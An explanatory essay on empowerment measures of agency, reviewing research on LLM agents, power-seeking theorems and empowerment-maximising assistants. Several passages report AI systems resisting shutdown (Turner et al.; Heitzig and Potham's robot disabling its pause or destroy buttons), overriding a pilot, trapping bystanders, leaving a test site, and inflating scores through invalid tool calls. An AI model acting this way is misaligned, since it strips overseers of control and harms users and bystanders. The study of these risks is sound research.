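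This matters little for a test of whether empowerment is above zero, but it means we can't rank powerful systems by certified values. Someone who types 1,000 characters on a keyboard of 30 keys has 4,907 bits of influence over the page, and we couldn't certify that from any feasible log without assumptions. If we assume that each key works independently of the others, pressing each one a few times is enough, but most of the estimate then comes from the assumption.

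Estimators without a guarantee can still work in practice. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of estimator on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. Lower-bound methods such as InfoNCE stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but could not give high estimates when the true value was high. Methods that model the whole distribution could, but they needed more data and tended to overestimate without it. *MIST* (2025) trains a network on artificial datasets with known mutual information, and the network outputs an uncertainty with each estimate.

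### What a low estimate leaves open

A lower bound of 0.3 bits means that the influence is at least 0.3 bits, but a lower bound of zero adds no information, because influence can't be negative. The bound may be zero because the actions make no difference, because the critic is too weak to detect the difference they make, or because the system kept doing the same thing.

To show that a system lacks influence, we need an upper limit on its empowerment. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm takes this limit from the highest-scoring action, but we can't score an action the system has never tried. If the idle car has five possible moves, a log of it idling is compatible with any one-step capacity from 0 to 2.32 bits, whether the log covers an hour or a year.

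Chance patterns in a small sample can also push an estimate above zero even when the actions have no effect. One safeguard is to shuffle the actions in the log, which breaks any link with the outcomes, and check that the estimate drops to about zero.

### Measuring language-model agents

Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner applied contrastive estimation to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions such as clicking a link. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they measure realised influence under each agent's actual policy $\pi$:

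$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is a single action, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, with long delays less likely than short ones. The average covers the states the agent visits. The result is called effective empowerment.

Their method converts each observation and action from text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. They then train two critics. One scores possible later observations given the current observation and the action, and the other uses the current observation alone. The estimate is the average difference between the two log-scores, which represents what the action adds. Because they trained on batches of 256, each critic's bound cannot exceed 8 bits, which is far above any value they report.

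InfoNCE gives a lower bound for each critic, but the difference between two such estimates can be too high or too low. Each critic also has its own undetermined scale, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave a bias. A positive estimate is therefore evidence of influence but does not guarantee a minimum amount of it.

They tested the method on text versions of two games. In one, the agent moved around a grid with boxes, and in the other it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both games are small, so they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting transitions in the same logs. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values was between 0.80 and 0.94. In one comparison, the average estimate was too high for the grid (0.149 bits against a direct value of 0.134) and too low for the Tower of Hanoi (0.223 against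 0.295).

Rewording the observations is a harder test, because counting treats every new wording as a new state. In the grid game, the typical error was 0.048 bits with varied wording, compared with 0.302 bits for counting. The Tower of Hanoi results contradict each other. One table gives a typical error of 0.127 bits with varied wording, but an appendix reports that the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, 0.27 bits below the direct value.

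Realised influence can also fall sharply while the rules of a game, and so the moves open to the agents, stay the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of the measured information may not be influence. In the grid game, each agent's goal was in its instructions but not in its observations, so a move to the right predicts the agent's later position partly because it reveals where the agent is heading. This is the barometer problem again, since the goal affects both the present move and the later ones.

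### Results on websites and with tools

The main test used WebArena, a set of imitations of common kinds of website where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI with Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are old by late-2026 standards. The OpenAI models completed only 5% to 17% of the tasks, depending on the model and the website.

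Song and colleagues compared estimated influence with a reward that was higher when an agent finished a task in fewer steps. They reported correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four websites (GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of a shop). On the shop's public pages, the relationship was flat. They suggest that agents there could reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices.

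The high correlations come from very little data. The paper calls them rank correlations, but with four models and no ties, rank correlations can only be multiples of 0.2. Its tables for the three OpenAI models give ordinary correlations of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83 on these websites, so these are probably the figures it reports. With only three models, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.83 about one time in five. GPT-4o ranked first for both influence and reward on all three websites, but on two of them the order of o3 and GPT-4o-mini for influence was the reverse of their order for reward.

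Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the rank correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited. However, 0.39 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.5 with 16 points.

The other realistic test was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, estimated influence rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, in the same order as reward. In the retail tasks, the order was reversed. The rank correlation over all six points was 0.71, which Song and colleagues present as descriptive only.

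The study also looked at single actions. In a modified version of the shop's administration site, agents had to find a username and password on another page and log in before starting work. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. Typing valid login details had an average estimated influence of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid details. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, where only 22 entries were invalid.

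The estimate can be negative, even though true mutual information can't, because it is the difference between two learned scores. It falls below zero when the critic that is given the action scores the real outcome lower than the critic that isn't, much as the overconfident program scored below zero on the lamp. The login result is still useful as a comparison, since it identifies the moment when an agent gains access to much more of the site without anyone labelling that moment in advance.

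### High scores for the wrong reasons

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much estimated influence as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It left the test site for outside websites in 43 of its 106 runs (40%), and the variety of outside pages raised its estimated influence. It made 130 visits to the real Reddit, 41 to Reddit's help pages and 49 to blank pages. The other models left less than half as often. Song and colleagues call leaving the site "jailbreaking", though they also describe the model as confusing the copy of Reddit with the real site.

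In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models made many different invalid tool calls. Each call produced a different error message, so the action predicted the next observation well, and the smaller models got higher empowerment scores than the largest.

These are failures if we want to measure capability, but the influence was partly real. Qwen's commands determined which pages it saw, and the invalid calls determined which errors came back. The retail result depends on the output variable. If we measured changes to the shop's records instead of the text the agent received, an invalid call would not count as influence.

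The study supports using estimated influence as a rough signal of capability when we already know that we are comparing agents. The theory also assumes agency, since the proof linking influence to average reward requires a system that favours actions with higher expected reward. The signal seems to work best when the agents differ in skill and can do at least some of the tasks.

Song and colleagues didn't test whether the measure separates agents from anything else. We could test this by running the estimator on a program that clicks links at random and on a fixed script that books flights competently. As with the coin-tossing and reliable thermostats, the random program would probably score well, while the script's true score would be zero if the log recorded everything the script responds to.

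### Estimating potential influence from a log

In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (October 2026), Garg, Myers and colleagues object that a system's influence under its current policy can be a very weak guide to its maximum influence. They present what they describe as the first method for estimating maximal empowerment from recorded data alone.

Their program invents a set of 50 numbered *skills*, each a different way of behaving, and adjusts them until their results are as easy to tell apart as possible. It never runs the skills. Instead, it predicts where each one would lead by joining short pieces of the log:

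$$F_z(y;\,s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,[y=s]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[F_z(y;\,x)\big]$$

The left side is the probability that the system is in state $y$ at a random time after it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. The random time is the present with probability $1-\gamma$, and $[y=s]$ is 1 if the system is already in $y$ and 0 otherwise. With probability $\gamma$, the time is later, so we move to the next state $x$ and repeat the calculation from there, with the skill choosing the action. Each row of the log supplies one step from $s$ to $x$, so the program can combine recorded steps into journeys that nobody made in full. The estimate is the mutual information between the skill's number and the later state, which can't exceed $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits.

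For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at the junctions and low in dead ends. When the robot had a ball to kick, the estimate peaked beside the ball and fell sharply just after each kick. In another maze, the estimate collapsed at the entrances to teleporters that sent the traveller to a random exit. Garg and colleagues judged all these results by whether they looked right, because nobody can calculate the true values in such large continuous worlds. When they adapted Song and colleagues' contrastive approach to the same data, it captured only the coarser trends, with a lot of noise.

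The method still depends on what the log contains. To stop the skills from relying on actions with unknown effects, the program penalises them for departing from the recorded behaviour. In one dataset, the robot nearly always dribbled the ball when nearby. With a mild penalty, estimated empowerment peaked at the ball. With a penalty ten times as strong, every skill dribbled, so the skills became indistinguishable and the map had a hole where the peak should have been. Garg and colleagues report that good estimates generally need the penalty to be set within about a factor of ten. They could tell which setting was wrong because they knew what the map should look like, but a program searching for unknown agents wouldn't have that information.

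The idle car is an extreme case of the same problem. A strong penalty keeps all 50 skills close to standing still, so the estimate is close to zero. A weak penalty lets the skills use moves that never appear in the log, so the estimate depends on whatever the model predicts for those moves. Someone has to drive the car with its remote control to find out what it can do.

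## When empowerment is high and the behaviour is unwanted

Suppose a burglar learns the code to a door lock. The burglar can now choose whether the door opens, which is one bit of empowerment, and will use that power to steal. A test that counts the burglar as an agent is correct, because agents can be harmful.

Harmful cases can also refute the ideas that high empowerment shows competence and that raising empowerment is good. The web agent that scored high on empowerment by wandering off its test site, and the small models whose invalid tool calls raised their scores, are evidence against the first idea. The second has more practical importance because researchers have built assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment.

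### From attaining goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, whose measure of goal revelation put the four heating controllers in a sensible order, also prove how it relates to success and to empowerment. They consider a robot that affects what a person can do, but doesn't know which of $N$ possible goals the person has. If $G$ is the goal, $A$ the person's actions and $\xi$ the sequence of states that follows, then

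$$B\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}$$

$B$ is a minimum that depends on how often the person attains the goal they pursue. The other three quantities are goal revelation, realised influence and empowerment. Empowerment here is closed-loop, and its output variable is the whole sequence of states.

Empowerment can't be lower than realised influence, because it is a maximum over all ways of acting and the person's actual way is one of them. Realised influence can't be lower than goal revelation, because the goal affects events only through the person's actions. The minimum $B$ comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal by looking at which goal the person attained. If the guess is usually right, events must reveal a lot about the goal, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts the success rate into bits. When all $N$ goals are equally likely and the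 person attains the one they pursue with average probability $c$,

$$B=\log_2 N-h(1-c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h$ is the uncertainty function from the thermostat example. With four goals, a success rate of 90% guarantees at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation, and certain success guarantees 2 bits. At 25%, which is no better than chance, the guarantee is zero, and it stays at zero for lower rates. The proof assumes that no sequence of events satisfies two goals at once.

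Frequent success therefore guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about success.

### Seven switches and four doors

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who stands in a hub, wants to enter one of four rooms, and has three steps. The hub also has a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. A robot can either let the switches work and keep the doors shut, or let the doors work and freeze the switches.

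If the switches work, each step has eight possible results, because the person can flip one of the seven switches or none. Three steps give $8^3$, or 512, different histories, so empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or never enter one. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
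|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole history | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment over the final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of entering the chosen room | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would keep the doors shut. The second row follows from the original formula, so counting whole histories does not cause this result. In three steps the person can produce 64 patterns of switches but end up in only five places. Adding switches can make the gap as large as we like.

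This case is a counterexample to the idea that raising empowerment is good, but the definition still correctly counts the person as an agent, because their empowerment is positive either way. The case also casts doubt on using empowerment to measure degrees of agency. The person gains 5.3 bits when the robot shuts the doors, but it would be strange to say that this makes them more of an agent.

Criteria based on realised influence do worse here. A person who keeps trying the shut doors has no effect on anything, so by these criteria they would stop counting as an agent as soon as the robot shut them in.

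### Crossed wires

Goal revelation isn't a safe target either, because it doesn't measure success, as in the example of the thermostat with crossed wires. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. Otherwise they fail in a way that looks the same whichever goal they had. An observer therefore learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing the rest of the time, for an average of 0.9 bits.

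Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that pursuing either goal produces the other's outcome. The person's success rate falls from 90% to zero, but an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays the same, because the swapped outcomes are just as easy to tell apart. Only $B$ reflects the drop in success, falling from 0.53 bits to zero.

A real person would soon notice and start pressing the other button. The example assumes that they keep acting as before, so it covers the time before they notice, or an interface too complicated to relearn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention earlier work that relied on this reaction, in which Siddharth Reddy and colleagues rewarded an interface for how predictable the user's commands were. Reddy's group assumed that people give more erratic commands when the controls are confusing.

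### Why skilled people use little of their empowerment

A person who always takes the same route to a given goal uses only as many routes as there are goals. With four equally likely goals, their actions carry at most 2 bits, whether the surroundings allow 3.70 bits or 9,000. To use all 9 bits of the switchboard, a person would have to flip switches at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that maximising directed information is the opposite of pursuing a goal, since it requires the randomness that pursuing a goal avoids.

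The difference between a person's empowerment and their realised influence is therefore not evidence of incompetence. Goal revelation can also be low for harmless reasons. If each of a hundred goals calls for one of the same two courses of action, watching the person reveals at most 1 bit about their goal, however well they act.

The 50,000 random situations that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated came from 1,000 environments with 50 states each, none designed to separate the two measures. In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation. In the rest, the measures disagreed about the top state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because picking one of 50 states at random would succeed only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the most goal revelation had more empowerment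 than 98% of the others.

But the simulation treated every outcome as a possible goal and left all the wires uncrossed, so neither kind of failure could occur. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### Systems that increase their own power

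A robot that acts to keep its own empowerment high has a direct reason to stop people from switching it off, because a switched-off robot has no empowerment. It also has a reason to collect resources, because in the Gaussian formula more power always increases empowerment, although each additional bit requires about four times as much power.

Systems with different goals may behave the same way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that maximise a reward function, which gives a value to each state of the world. It proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

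To see why, suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, and is switched off in only one of them. If it cares only about its average reward in the long run, it should go to the state with the highest reward. When any four different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, the off state has the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so avoiding it is best in the other three quarters. With 1,000 final states, avoiding it is best in 99.9% of the orders. The general theorem uses the same kind of reshuffling, and also covers cycles of states and some random transitions.

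Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state $s$ by how well it could do on average across many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, and $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect starting from $s$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current state, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

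Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can immediately move to any one of $k$ states and stay there. Its POWER is the expected value of the largest of the $k$ rewards, which is $k/(k+1)$. Its empowerment is $\log_2 k$.

| Number of states on offer | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 7.64 |

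Going from 100 options to 200 hardly increases POWER, because one of the first 100 is probably very good already. But it adds one bit of empowerment, as much as going from one option to two. On these assumptions, a system that maximised its own empowerment would have more reason to keep expanding than one that maximised POWER.

Empowerment and POWER can also disagree when the number of options at each moment is the same. Suppose one restaurant offers two set menus, each covering lunch and dinner, while another lets guests choose between the same two lunches and then between the same two dinners. If we measure the outcome at a single moment, empowerment is 1 bit at lunch and 1 bit at dinner in both restaurants. But guests have more control in the second, and POWER is higher there. Turner and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and suggest that measuring empowerment over the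 whole sequence of states could capture the difference.

Like objective empowerment, POWER overstates the power of people who lack knowledge. As Turner and colleagues point out, some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say we have the power to win it. They therefore also define a version of POWER, comparable to subjective empowerment, that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

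The theorems of Turner and colleagues make demanding assumptions. The environment is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in and acts perfectly. The result about shutdown also requires an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward. "Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counting equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. It is only a conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

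The result is not true by definition either. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the action that leads to less POWER is best for two thirds of randomly chosen reward functions.

A machine that resists shutdown would be a true positive for a test of agency, perhaps an unusually clear one. Such a machine would count against the idea that more empowerment is better regardless of who has it.

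### Helping people without knowing their goals

An assistant that raises a person's empowerment can help without knowing what the person wants. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed using empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Their proposal combines the person's empowerment, the robot's own, and the person's influence over the robot. A robot could follow this proposal without interpreting words such as "harm". According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Vivek Myers and colleagues later scaled up this kind of assistance with contrastive learning, without inferring what people want.

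*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares the approach with the usual alternative, in which an assistant guesses the person's goal from their behaviour. In its simulation, a person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it couldn't see the person's goal.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
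|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues, so they stayed stuck. The empowering assistant avoided this problem but was slower. When the person started in a corner, the guessing assistant succeeded at least 90% of the time, so the empowering assistant's advantage was much smaller.

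Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a program that could override their controls. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary program, and 33% of the time with a version whose reward included a bonus for empowerment. With the second version, they agreed more strongly that the program had made parts of the task easier. They also felt more in control on average, but this difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions.

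The program calculated the bonus by simulating ten random flights from the current state and measuring how widely their final positions varied. This shows how far the spacecraft could go, whoever is steering, so it wasn't a true measure of the person's empowerment. Random gusts would also count as control, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if noise is about the same everywhere.

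When the bonus had too much weight, the program overrode the pilot and hovered. A hovering spacecraft can still go in many directions, while one that has landed can't, so the program kept options open by preventing the pilot from landing as they wanted. The robot that shut the doors made the same mistake.

### What happens to everyone else

Du and colleagues studied one person at a time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. The simulated world is a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant learns to maximise the user's empowerment and gets no reward or penalty for what happens to the bystander.

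Yang and colleagues measured how much a person's next move reveals about their position three steps later, with every move equally likely. This is mutual information, not channel capacity. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its total for the bystander over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. For comparison, they trained assistants to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered in 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

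| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference also harmed bystanders. It did worse than empowerment in every row, though the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that estimated the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

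The 27% and 31% are weak evidence that the more capable empowering assistants were bad for bystanders in general. Any drop counts under the paper's definition, however small, and if an assistant affected bystanders no differently from a random one, chance alone would produce a drop in about half of the layouts. The layouts with the largest losses are a better reason for concern. One assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would have done nothing for the user.

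The measure also misses some kinds of interference. It is calculated from simulations in which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. It therefore detects a box already in the bystander's way, but not an assistant that would move one there as soon as the bystander tried to pass.

One repair is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this *joint empowerment* on another 110 layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could use their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Joint empowerment requires information about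 what every bystander can do, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond to these problems by replacing channel capacity with a measure of which goals a person can attain. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal $g$ on a list, the robot estimates $C_g$, the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

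$$P_i=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. A person who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose then has 1 bit of power. A person who has an even chance of attaining any of four goals has 0 bits, because $4\times(1/2)^2$ is 1.

This solves both of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, if we use their lists of goals and ignore delay. When the doors work, the person has 2 bits of power, and when only the switches work, every $C_g$ is zero and the score is minus infinity. Crossing the wires takes the score from 0.70 bits to minus infinity. (Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite scores by requiring that every state, including the current one, satisfies at least one goal on the list.)

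The measure also accounts for human error. Suppose people are 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With 19 options, they pick the right one 53% of the time, and their power is at its maximum of about 2.4 bits. With 100 options, they are right only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.5 bits. Their empowerment, however, rises to 6.64 bits, so a robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

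A robot using the new measure may also ask people to confirm their orders. In one example, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Asking for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the person may slip while confirming.

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

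$$P=-\log_2\sum_i 2^{-\theta P_i}$$

Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and a user and a bystander have 1 bit of power each, which gives the group a score of 0. If an assistant raised the user to 10 bits and reduced the bystander to zero, the sum of their power would rise from 2 bits to 10, but the group's score would fall slightly below 0. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's loss. If $\theta$ is 3, even unlimited gains for seven other people who start with 1 bit each couldn't make up for one bystander's loss. This way of scoring would protect bystanders better than joint empowerment, but Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

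A robot that maximised this score might still resist people. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it, and the robot can enable or disable each. For most settings of their model, it disables the destroy button, because it could never help anyone after being destroyed. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if people would use it often or depend heavily on the robot's help. In one simulation, it disabled the pause button when the chance of a pause at each step was above about 1 in 11. So shutdown avoidance can follow from a goal of empowering people, as well as from the arbitrary rewards that Turner and colleagues studied.

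Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, and might gain more power for itself than it gives to them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists nearly the same side effects. Both papers leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so raises human power as the formula measures it. This gives little reassurance if the formula leaves something out. Partly for this reason, Heitzig and Potham have the robot favour high-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

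The main drawback of the approach is that it needs a list of goals, which empowerment does not need. Suppose the list contains "go outside" and sixteen kinds of tea. A person with a locked front door and a kitchen that serves every kind then has 4 bits of power, while a person with an open front door and no kitchen has none. If the list had "drink tea" as a single goal, the two would have equal power. Heitzig and Potham recognise that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the result, and that someone could manipulate the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot which maximises the measure can exploit the choice of list.

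To avoid choosing among goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal. For the person in the hub, that brings back the original problem. Each of the 64 switch patterns becomes a goal that the person can reach within three steps, so if we ignore delay, the switches give 6 bits of power and the doors give 2.32. These are the same as the empowerment values for the final state, so the robot would shut the doors again.
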